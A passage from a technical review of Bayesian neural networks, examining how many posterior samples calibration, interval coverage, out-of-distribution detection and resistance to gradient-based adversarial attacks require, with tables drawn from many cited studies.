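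NLL follows the 1/S law closely. Its excess over the 50-sample value is 0.029 with one sample, 0.015 with two and 0.006 with five. Going from 10 samples to 50 takes five times as much computation and lowers ECE by 0.001, which is half the standard deviation across seeds. With five samples, AUROC is within 0.003 of its 50-sample value. However, one set of AUROC figures may be a copying error, because Shihab and colleagues give the same values for MNLI and a shifted dataset, 0.821 for ten samples and 0.731 for an ordinary adapter.

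The ordinary adapter, which needs one pass, has an ECE of 0.052 and an NLL of 0.452. A single draw from the Bayesian adapter lowers ECE to 0.038, which is more than half of the improvement achieved with ten samples. Hülskamp and colleagues found the opposite, with one draw performing worse than the mean network. However, the ordinary adapter is not the Bayesian adapter's mean network. The two have different priors, and part of the single-draw improvement may come from that difference.

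Pruned image classifiers give a less tidy picture. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel (2026), in *SoU-RHS*, trained convolutional networks with six layers of 256 filters, the pattern detectors that such networks slide across an image. Their prior pushes whole filters towards zero, so that they can delete the weak ones. On CIFAR-100, 426 of the 1,536 filters remain. They then sampled the remaining weights from a variational posterior and compared the averages with an unpruned, deterministic network. Adding their reported differences to that network's scores gives these values:

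| Dataset | ECE: 2 samples | 10 | 100 | NLL: 2 samples | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.082 | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

NLL improves with every increase in S, but ECE more than triples on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, ECE falls to 0.010 at five samples, then rises slightly. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel do not explain the increase, but underconfidence must be part of the cause. If every confidence bin were overconfident at ten samples, ECE would equal average confidence minus accuracy. Confidence falls as S grows, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 60.1 percent at two samples to 62.3 percent at ten, so ECE would have fallen instead of rising. A temperature below 1 would probably recover much of the lost calibration, and choosing a small S to get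 a low ECE would needlessly lower accuracy and worsen NLL.

The standard deviations for these ECE figures are at most 0.002, but they come from evaluating the same trained network 100 times. They measure sampling noise and leave out the variation between training runs, which may well be larger.

Pruning greatly reduces the computation needed for sampling. Ten passes through the pruned network take 0.62 times as much arithmetic as one pass through the unpruned network on CIFAR-100, 0.21 times as much on CIFAR-10, 0.05 times as much on SVHN (a dataset of house numbers) and 1.11 times as much on Tiny-ImageNet. Pruning also lowers accuracy on most datasets. With ten samples, the pruned network is 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the unpruned one on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, but 1.2 points more accurate on Tiny-ImageNet.

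Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared 50, 200 and 500 passes of Monte Carlo dropout and found no significant difference. They drew points in a plane from two classes that overlapped so heavily that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74 percent of the time. Because they generated the data from a known formula, they could compare predictions with the true probability at every point, without sorting them into bins. Their network had three hidden layers of 200 units and a dropout rate of 0.3, and they kept the best of 20 training runs.

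The 1 − 1/S rule predicts this null result, since 50 independent samples already achieve 98 percent of the possible gain in Brier score. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether five or ten passes would have been enough. More passes did not noticeably change two errors in the sparse outer region of one dataset, where the network's probabilities were too low at moderate distances from the centre and too high further out.

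### Why intervals need more samples than averages

A forecast of a quantity, unlike a class label, often comes with an interval. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, and how often it actually does is called its coverage. Estimating the ends of the interval can take hundreds of posterior samples.

Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026), in *Beyond Car Sharing*, forecast how much spare computing power the cars near a mobile-phone base station will offer one second later, so that an operator can decide how many computing tasks to accept. They reconstructed the traffic from the GPS records of 10,223 Beijing taxis and assumed that every car carries the same processor. They gave each of 45 base stations its own BNN, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and a variational posterior, and used four days of data for training, the fifth for calibration and the sixth for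 testing. Each network's inputs are the previous 300 seconds of capacity and seven calendar features.

As the number of posterior samples, S, increased from 25 to 1,000, the accuracy of the mean forecast barely changed, but coverage became much more consistent. Among the 15 stations with the most variable traffic, the spread in the 95 percent interval's coverage across stations and repeated trials fell from 14.3 percentage points at S = 25 to 1.9 at S = 1,000.

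The explanation lies in how one estimates a quantile, the value below which a given share α of a distribution falls. The ends of a 95 percent interval are the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles. For S independent samples with standard deviation σ, the standard errors of the mean and of a quantile are

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt S}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat q_\alpha) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{S}}$$

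where $f(q_\alpha)$ is the density of the distribution at the quantile. All the samples contribute to the mean, but only those near the quantile help to locate it, and in the tail there are few. For a normal distribution, the standard error of the 2.5 percent quantile is 2.67σ/√S, so estimating it as precisely as the mean takes about seven times as many samples.

Coverage also requires more samples than NLL or the Brier score. The sampling penalty on those two scores shrinks as 1/S, but coverage changes roughly in proportion to the error in the quantile, so its spread shrinks only as 1/√S. Using 40 times as many samples should reduce that spread by a factor of 6.3. The measured factor was 7.5, but the agreement can only be rough because the measured spread includes real differences between stations. A small S also creates a bias. The widest interval that can be read directly off 25 samples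 runs from the lowest to the highest, and on average it contains only 24/26, or 92 percent, of the distribution.

The operator's decisions nevertheless changed little beyond S = 100. Using 100 samples instead of 1,000 changed the median gap from a policy with perfect foresight by at most 0.02 percentage points. Lobato and colleagues tested two decision rules, one that accepts tasks up to a chosen quantile of the forecast capacity and one that accepts them up to the average of the lowest forecasts. The strictest setting they tried was 10 percent, which with 100 samples means the tenth-lowest forecast or the average of the ten lowest. Both are much easier to estimate than a 2.5 percent quantile. The mean forecasts were also off by only about 1 percent of capacity, so a small error in the quantile changes the accepted load very little. An operator who tolerated a shortage only once in 1,000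 decisions would need far more samples.

Extra samples make coverage more consistent without making it correct. Lobato and colleagues tuned the temperature for the 95 percent interval alone. That interval covered 95.7 percent of the true values at the median station, but across the 50, 80, 90 and 95 percent intervals, stated and actual coverage differed by an average of 13.2 percentage points.

A large S is also computationally practical in this application. The BNN has only about 22,000 weights in its main layers, so 1,000 passes take roughly 22 million multiplications, compared with about seven billion for LLaMA-2-7B to process a single word.

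### What temperature scaling achieves in one pass

None of these experiments shows that averaging improves calibration more than temperature scaling does on familiar inputs. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They argued that comparing log-likelihoods at the default temperature of 1 can rank methods almost arbitrarily, because that temperature may happen to suit one method better than another. They therefore used the calibrated log-likelihood, which is computed after giving each method, whether a single network or an average, its own best temperature. They split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on one half and scored the other, swapped the halves, and averaged the results over five such splits.

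The next table shows the negative of this score, so lower is better, for four networks on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian methods average ten samples.

| Network | Single network | Variational inference | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.201 | 0.224 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.153 | not tested |
| ResNet-164 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.146 | not tested |
| WideResNet | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.119 |

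On the last three networks, ten passes through a BNN differ in calibration from one pass through an ordinary network by no more than 0.006. Much of the Bayesian methods' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with networks whose temperature was poorly chosen. On VGG16, however, variational inference improves on the single network by 0.039.

The case for averaging is stronger on CIFAR-100. For the WideResNet with variational inference, the score is 1.004 with one sample, 0.767 with five, 0.727 with ten and 0.685 with 100, while the temperature-scaled single network scores 0.797. The BNN has therefore overtaken the single network by five samples. At ten samples both have an error rate of 19.3 percent, so the BNN's lead of 0.070 reflects better probabilities rather than more correct labels. Averaging lowers confidence mainly on the images where the sampled networks disagree, which temperature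 scaling can't reproduce because it applies the same T to every prediction. Even so, ten samples provide 87 percent of the improvement that 100 samples make over one.

Ashukha and colleagues also warn against ranking models by ECE. A bin with few predictions has a noisy accuracy, and because ECE takes absolute values, the noise adds to the score instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model whose 10,000 predictions fell evenly into 15 bins would still have an ECE of about 0.012. This bias differs between models because it depends on how their predictions are spread over the bins. ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. A version that covers all classes and gives each bin the same number of predictions did no better, since its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and with the cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. Comparing ECE across values of S within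 one model is safer than comparing it across models, but even then a change of 0.001 means little.

Averaged predictions can be badly calibrated. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the image. Accuracy improved, but the log-likelihood at the default temperature got worse. After temperature scaling, the ensemble with random crops did better than the one without, so comparing only the unscaled log-likelihoods would have favored the worse method. They traced the problem to very severe crops, and milder ones left the calibration intact.

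Later results do not clearly favour either temperature scaling or posterior sampling. In Kristiadi and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling had a clearly worse NLL than posterior sampling only on CIFAR-100. Shihab and colleagues tested temperature scaling only on shifted data, where it usually works less well. Even there, it reduced an ordinary adapter's ECE from 0.098 to 0.064 in one pass, about two-thirds of the Bayesian adapter's improvement with ten passes. A network trained to imitate the ten-sample average had a slightly lower ECE of 0.059, also in one pass.

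Mouallem Rosa and Arbel did not include a temperature-scaled network. Their deterministic network is severely overconfident on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.264 after 500 passes through the training data without augmentation. Guo and colleagues removed most of a comparable error on the same dataset by fitting a single temperature. The pruned BNN's ECE with ten samples is 0.057, much lower than the deterministic network's, but temperature scaling might lower the deterministic network's ECE at least as far.

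## Shifted inputs and out-of-distribution detection

On familiar inputs, a single network with a well-chosen temperature often does about as well as a BNN. A BNN should do better on unfamiliar inputs, because a temperature fitted on familiar data carries no information about other data, while sampled networks can disagree about an input that none of them has learned to handle.

### Why the samples should disagree

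A linear model shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each weight has an independent normal prior with variance α², and the training labels contain noise of variance σ². Take a test input of length 1 that points along one of the principal directions of the training data. Across posterior samples, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + \lambda/\sigma^2}$$

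where λ is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along that direction. If α² and σ² are both 1 and λ is 999, the variance is 0.001 and the samples nearly agree. If no training input has any component in that direction, λ is 0 and the variance is 1, the same as under the prior. Samples agree where they had to fit data and keep the prior's full spread everywhere else.

A neural network's output is roughly linear in its weights near their mean. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance, the output variance is about $g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$. Posterior samples therefore disagree more on a new input only if the output there depends on weights that the training data constrain poorly, and only if the approximate posterior represents that uncertainty.

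Both conditions can fail. If only the last layer is Bayesian, the fixed layers below it may turn a picture of a house number into much the same internal features as a picture of a truck, and every sampled last layer will then classify the picture as a truck. The other failure comes from drawing all the samples from one region of weight space, where networks tend to extrapolate alike. Suppose networks in one region tell cats from dogs by their ears, networks in another use the fur, and both kinds fit the training photographs. For an animal with a dog's ears and a cat's fur, 100 samples from the ear region might all give "dog" a probability near 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their mutual information is about 0.001 nats. Two networks, one from each region, that give "dog" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have a mutual information of 0.49 nats. Drawing a thousand more samples from the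 ear region would only make the estimate of 0.001 more precise.

### Corrupted photographs

In the best-known test of these ideas, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) applied their full set of distortions to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The next table shows the median Brier score and the median and upper quartile of ECE over these versions. The Brier scores are sums over the classes.

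| Method | Passes | CIFAR-10: Brier | ECE | ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet: Brier | ECE | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 128 | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 128 | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
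| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling works less well as the shift grows, because it corrects for the overconfidence the network shows on clean images, and the overconfidence on badly blurred ones is much larger. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers simulated shift by randomly replacing categories, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the unscaled network.

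However, posterior sampling does not reliably solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, dropout with 128 passes has an upper-quartile ECE of 0.174, only slightly better than the 0.180 of temperature scaling with one pass. On ImageNet, dropout improves ECE but has a worse Brier score than the plain single network. The ensemble needs ten passes and beats dropout on every measure in the table except median ECE on CIFAR-10, where the two are close. Doubling the number of filters in the single network did not make it match the ensemble, though later comparisons with larger single networks cast doubt on whether ensembles have a special advantage under shift.

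Ovadia and colleagues also varied the number of samples, which few later studies have done. They plotted the Brier score on CIFAR-10 under increasing Gaussian blur for different sample counts. For dropout and variational inference, the returns diminished beyond five samples. For ensembles of up to 50 networks, five networks gave most of the gain. This matches the 1 − 1/S rule, under which five networks should achieve 82 percent of the improvement that 50 achieve over one. The rule's derivation makes no assumption about the source of the input, so it also holds for blurred images. Shift can make the samples disagree more, which increases the gain, but it does not increase the number of samples needed to obtain a given share of that gain.

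Extra samples had little effect when only the last layer was Bayesian. These samples take very little compute, because the rest of the network runs only once, but they evidently differ too little from one another to be useful. Last-layer methods also did worse than the plain network on corrupted images and on SVHN, a set of house-number images used as out-of-distribution inputs for the CIFAR-10 models.

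Temperature scaling produced the highest predictive entropy of all the methods on SVHN. This does not make it the best detector, because a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of familiar inputs. A detector must separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and Ovadia and colleagues published entropy histograms instead of AUROC values, which would measure that separation.

The ranking of methods depended on the data. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean images but clearly the best Brier score under strong shift. Ensembles did best in a test where classifiers trained on ten classes of bacterial DNA sequences also received sequences from 60 other classes, but less than 65 percent of the predictions they made with at least 90 percent confidence were correct.

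### A more accurate posterior that predicts worse

Dropout and variational inference are crude approximations, so their weaknesses may come from approximation error. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by running HMC on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Each sample took 70,248 passes over the training data, and the full run took more than 60 million.

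The following table gives each method's percent accuracy on clean images and its average percent accuracy on the corrupted ones across all distortions and strengths. The last column is the total variation distance between a method's probabilities and HMC's on clean images, where 0 means identical. HMC's entry compares one chain with the other two. SGLD and SGHMC are stochastic-gradient samplers.

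| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 0.074 |
| SGHMC with cyclical steps | 89.6 | 76.4 | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 0.190 |

HMC beats the 50-network ensemble by about one percentage point on clean images, but on corrupted images it trails the ensemble by six points and does no better than a single network. The cyclical sampler, whose predictions are closest to HMC's, is also less robust than the simpler SGLD. All of these networks were trained without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that practitioners normally use, because augmentation has no clear interpretation as a Bayesian likelihood. The single network is therefore weaker than those used in practice.

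HMC was nevertheless good at detecting unfamiliar images. When low confidence was used to flag them, HMC reached an AUROC of 0.881 on SVHN, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, whose images are more like the training data, the scores were 0.857 and 0.853. Two specialized detectors that use a single network did much better on SVHN. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small adjustment to the image, reached 0.967. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes, reached 0.991.

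The tests on corrupted and unfamiliar images used a fixed number of samples. On clean data, Izmailov and colleagues varied the number of chains and found that two or three performed only slightly better than one for the same total computation.

### Weights that the training data never test

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains HMC's failure. In its most striking example, strong pixelation reduced a BNN sampled with HMC to 44 percent accuracy, while an ordinary network kept 69 percent. The ordinary network used the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density.

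The paper's simplest example uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a black background. Some pixels near the border are zero in every training image. The weights attached to these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect how well the network fits the training data. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights equals its prior. Correct HMC sampling therefore draws the weight at random from the prior, while MAP training sets it to the prior's most probable value, which is zero.

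Suppose 64 pixels are dead, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.2, and a test image has a grey border that gives these pixels the value 0.5. The input to each unit in the first layer then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 × √64, or 0.8. Every unit in every posterior sample gets a different shift. In the MAP network the shift is zero, so the border doesn't affect the output.

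Averaging many samples doesn't cancel the shifts in the BNN, although their mean is zero and they would cancel in a linear model. A typical hidden unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If its input would have been 0 without the border, positive shifts raise its output and negative shifts leave it at 0, so its average output with the border is 0.8/√(2π), or 0.32. Later layers and the softmax distort the result further. Drawing more samples estimates the distorted average more precisely but doesn't remove the distortion.

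The same looseness can help detection while it harms classification. A dead pixel is a direction with λ = 0 in the linear model above, so the samples' predictions scatter when an input activates it. The scatter lowers the BNN's confidence, which correctly flags the input as shifted, but it can also make the predicted label wrong. This would explain why HMC is good at detecting shifted inputs but classifies corrupted images poorly.

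The same argument applies to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant throughout the training set, and a dead pixel is the simplest case. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, have the problem when such a sum is constant within small patches. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so their differences vary little in training, and random noise changes those differences. Rotating or moving an image mostly preserves such regularities. The measured results fit this pattern, as noise hurt the BNNs most and they performed best under shearing, scaling, rotation and translation.

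A more direct test supports the mechanism. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data vary least. The BNN's accuracy fell, while the MAP network's hardly changed. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, both networks lost about the same amount of accuracy.

Deep ensembles avoid this failure because each member is approximately a MAP solution, so its weights are near zero in directions the training data did not test. On MNIST with fog or altered brightness, the accuracy of a convolutional BNN with one choice of prior fell to the level of random guessing, while a ten-network ensemble stayed above 90 percent. The ensemble was more robust in this case because it approximates the posterior less faithfully.

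Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues made BNNs more robust to shift by changing the prior. They gave the first-layer weights a normal prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance shrinks to ε and the sampled weights stay near zero. With this prior, a fully connected BNN on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 became competitive with deep ensembles under shift. However, the CIFAR-10 model still did worse than the MAP network on images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a further change to its prior. Each of these BNNs averaged 90 samples from one chain, and drawing more samples from the old posterior could not have produced the same improvement as changing the prior.

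### Whether the chains covered the posterior

In the blog post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that accurate Bayesian inference cannot perform worse than ordinary training, because Bayesian updating is the best possible use of information. Bushnaq concludes that the sampler must be at fault. Broad basins occupy more volume in weight space and should contain the simpler functions that generalize well, but Bushnaq thinks the HMC chains jump quickly between basins and spend too little time in the broad ones.

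The evidence comes from a convergence statistic called $\hat R$, which compares the variation in the pooled samples with the variation inside each chain. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. Izmailov and colleagues found values below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on a set of film reviews. They found mostly small values for the weights, but also some very large ones, and acknowledge that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space. Bushnaq replies that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so agreement between predictions cannot establish that the chains sampled it properly.

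That reply is right that the prediction statistic can't prove convergence, since three chains can agree and all be wrong. But large $\hat R$ values for weights prove little either. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing the function, so two chains can explore different regions of weight space and still produce the same predictions. Sommer and Rügamer consider weight-based diagnostics uninformative for this reason and prediction-based ones potentially misleading. They add that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large BNN with a realistic amount of computation, and that the early HMC work had enough compute for only a few chains.

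Poor coverage is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure under shift. HMC did generalize better than ordinary training on clean images, which Bushnaq omits when describing the paper. The dead-pixel result is a theorem about the exact posterior, so it would hold even for a perfect sampler. The theorem is consistent with the optimality of Bayesian updating, which holds on average over problems that the prior describes correctly. A prior under which border pixels are as likely to matter as any others describes digit recognition badly. Changing only the first-layer prior removed much of the damage, which would be unexpected if the chains' failure to find broad basins had caused it.

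### Shifts that occur in practice

Adding noise to a test set is convenient but artificial. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) instead uses six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts arise from real applications. One task is to estimate the wealth of African regions from satellite images, with separate scores for urban and rural areas. Others involve wildlife photographs, online comments and product reviews. For five of the six datasets, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network.

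"Beyond Deep Ensembles" compared approximations that cover one region of the posterior with ensembles of those approximations. An ensemble might combine several variational posteriors from separate training runs. Ensembling generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. Because the experiment varied how much of the posterior was covered, it provides evidence about the diversity of the samples, not their number.

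Ensembles failed at fine-tuning large language models. On this task, variational inference on the last layer alone had much better accuracy than the other methods, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, had the best calibration. Ensembles may have failed because every member starts from the same pretrained weights and ends up in the same region of weight space. That cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the image networks also started from pretrained weights.

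*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also supports the value of a wide posterior. It compares a Bayesian adapter for language models with several alternatives on questions from fields outside the adapter's training data. The Bayesian adapter had the lowest ECE in computer science, law and health, while a Laplace approximation did better in engineering. In a separate check, shrinking the posterior almost to a point and removing the normalizing flow lowered accuracy from 81.6 to 77.8 percent and raised ECE from 5.7 to 9.8 percent, almost exactly the results of an ordinary adapter. The check shows that the gain came from the Bayesian parts of the method, but not how many samples it requires.

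### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in recent models

The clearest evidence on diversity comes from a language model. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 on science textbooks. This layer holds 218 million of the model's eight billion weights, and the rest stayed fixed. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel and kept only the final weights of each. The resulting models then predicted the missing last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan, which served as the unfamiliar input.

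| Model | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – |
| One ordinary fine-tuned network | 0.80 | – |
| Samples from one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten chains raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, and using their disagreement as the score raises it to 0.95. With samples from a single chain, disagreement was higher for the English statement than for the Samoan one in 83 percent of the possible pairs, which is far worse than chance. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one region, so its samples were too similar and gave a false impression of certainty. Similarity alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, though, so something must also have made these samples agree more on Samoan than on English.

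The result is less decisive than it appears. Telling Samoan from English is easy, and with 100 statements in each language, an AUROC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The Bayesian model was also slightly worse at its main task, with a loss of 4.40 on the English statements against 4.20 for the ordinary network. Most importantly, Duffield and colleagues did not compare the ten chains with ten ordinary networks trained separately, so the gain may come mostly from the separate runs rather than from the noise that makes SGHMC Bayesian. They also fixed the number of chains at ten, so the experiment doesn't show how the results change with S.

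The shape of the posterior can matter even without separate training runs. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, $W = AB^\top$, and apply variational inference to $A$ and $B$. Changing one entry of $A$ alters a whole row of $W$, so the sampled weights vary together. The next table compares the AUROC of this low-rank posterior, the usual independent posterior, and a deep ensemble of five networks for detecting unfamiliar data, averaged over four or five training runs.

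| Training data and unfamiliar data | Independent weights | Low-rank | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive-care patients; newborns | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Air quality in Beijing; in Guangzhou | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews; news articles | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |

For air quality, the independent posterior detects nothing, while the low-rank one nearly matches the ensemble. Differences on the other two tasks are small compared with the variation between runs. Toure and Stephens also list an AUROC of 0.500 for a deterministic network on all three tasks, but they score inputs by disagreement between samples, which a single pass can't produce. On the two classification tasks, the network's predictive entropy might have detected many of the out-of-distribution inputs. They vary the form of the posterior and report each method at one sampling budget, so these results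 don't show the effect of S either.

Scarce training data should favour BNNs, because less data leaves more of the weights poorly constrained. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that BNNs can be less accurate than MAP networks when data are scarce. These findings are compatible, since poorly constrained weights can improve out-of-distribution detection while making classification less accurate. None of these tests includes out-of-distribution inputs deliberately designed to look familiar, which are harder for any detector to catch.

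### Sample count against diversity

A simple calculation separates the two influences. Suppose a detector uses the variance of S independent, normally distributed outputs as its alarm score, and that the true variance on every unfamiliar input is r times that on every familiar one. The AUROC is then the probability that a variable from the F distribution, with S − 1 and S − 1 degrees of freedom, falls below r:

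| True variance ratio (r) | S = 2 | S = 5 | S = 10 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the posterior's predictions spread out much more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, five samples are nearly enough for detection. When the spread only doubles, going from 10 samples to 100 is worthwhile for detection, even though it would hardly change the Brier score. If the spread is the same on both, adding samples doesn't help. If the samples agree more on unfamiliar inputs, as those from the single Llama chain did, adding samples makes the detector more consistently wrong. Because real inputs vary within each group, the AUROC levels off below 1, at a value that depends on the posterior and the score.

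No experiment described here plots OOD AUROC against S, so we don't know how often the middle row applies. The Brier score under blur levels off after about five samples, but it doesn't measure detection. The larger differences in detection came from changing where the samples lie, by going from one chain to ten on Llama 3 and from independent to correlated weights on the air-quality data. For a system that can run ten passes, these results favour using them on separately trained networks or chains rather than on ten draws from one region. Ninety more draws from that region would help only if its networks already disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

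## Adversarial attacks: the vanishing-gradient argument and its re-evaluation

Unlike noise or fog, an adversarial attack alters an image in the way that most harms the classifier's prediction. Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD find this alteration by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. For a BNN, that gradient is an average over posterior samples, and some researchers have argued that it averages out to zero. If they were right, a gradient attack would have no gradient to follow against a BNN with enough samples, and extra samples would improve security as well as the predicted probabilities.

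### Why the gradients should cancel

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti et al., 2020) starts from the geometry of the data. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and most points in that space look like static. The images that look like digits lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. An image that moves along this surface turns into other plausible digits, but it stops resembling anything in the training data if it leaves the surface.

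The theorem assumes a very wide network, trained to completion on unlimited data from the manifold, and a prior that doesn't favour one well-fitting set of weights over another. Every sampled network then fits the labels perfectly, so its loss is zero everywhere on the manifold. Any gradient there must be perpendicular to the manifold, a direction in which the data do not constrain the network. Carbone and colleagues then show that for any weights with perpendicular gradient v, other weights give the same predictions on the manifold but have gradient −v. Both fit the data equally well, so they get the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel in the average, even though an attacker could fool either network alone.

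The last step has a gap, because the existence of mirror images doesn't guarantee that the posterior puts equal total probability on each side. In a follow-up, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, call the 2020 result a conjecture and prove a version of it. They use the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent normal priors becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that has convenient exact formulas. Its average output at an input x is a weighted sum over the training inputs $x_i$:

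$$m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the labels. Suppose for simplicity that k is a function g of the dot product $x \cdot x_i$. The slope of m in a direction v is then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)$$

If the manifold is a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, every $v \cdot x_i$ is zero, so the slope is zero. The kernels of ordinary fully connected networks also depend on the length of x, but this only adds a term proportional to $v \cdot x$, which is also zero.

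The new proof works for a training set of any size, but it requires infinite width and a flat manifold. The MNIST border pixels that are zero in every training image satisfy the flatness condition exactly, but the surface of digit images as a whole is surely curved. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved surface, because the nearest training points often dominate a prediction and the surface is nearly flat close up.

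They also state the result for the network's output instead of its loss. This is more informative because a network with exactly zero loss is at a minimum of its loss, so its loss gradient would be zero even without averaging.

A posterior of two networks illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and let u be the signed distance that an attacker moves a cat photograph off the manifold. Network A's logit for "cat" is 2 + 5u and network B's is 2 − 5u, so the logits are equal at u = 0 and change by equal and opposite amounts as u changes.

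| | Slope of the loss at u = 0 | P(cat) at u = 0 | P(cat) at u = −0.5 | P(cat) at u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −0.60 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

An attacker targeting network A alone follows the slope to u = −0.5, where the network answers "dog". The same move fails against the average because network B's confidence rises as network A's falls.

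### Why the number of samples looked decisive

If the sampled gradients of one pixel have mean μ and standard deviation τ, the average over S independent samples has an expected square of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar g_S^{\,2}\bigr] = \mu^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{S}$$

In the two-network example, μ is 0 and τ is 0.60, so the typical size of the averaged gradient falls from 0.60 with one sample to 0.06 with 100 and 0.006 with 10,000. On this account, an attacker can use the gradient when a BNN averages only a few samples, but not when it averages thousands.

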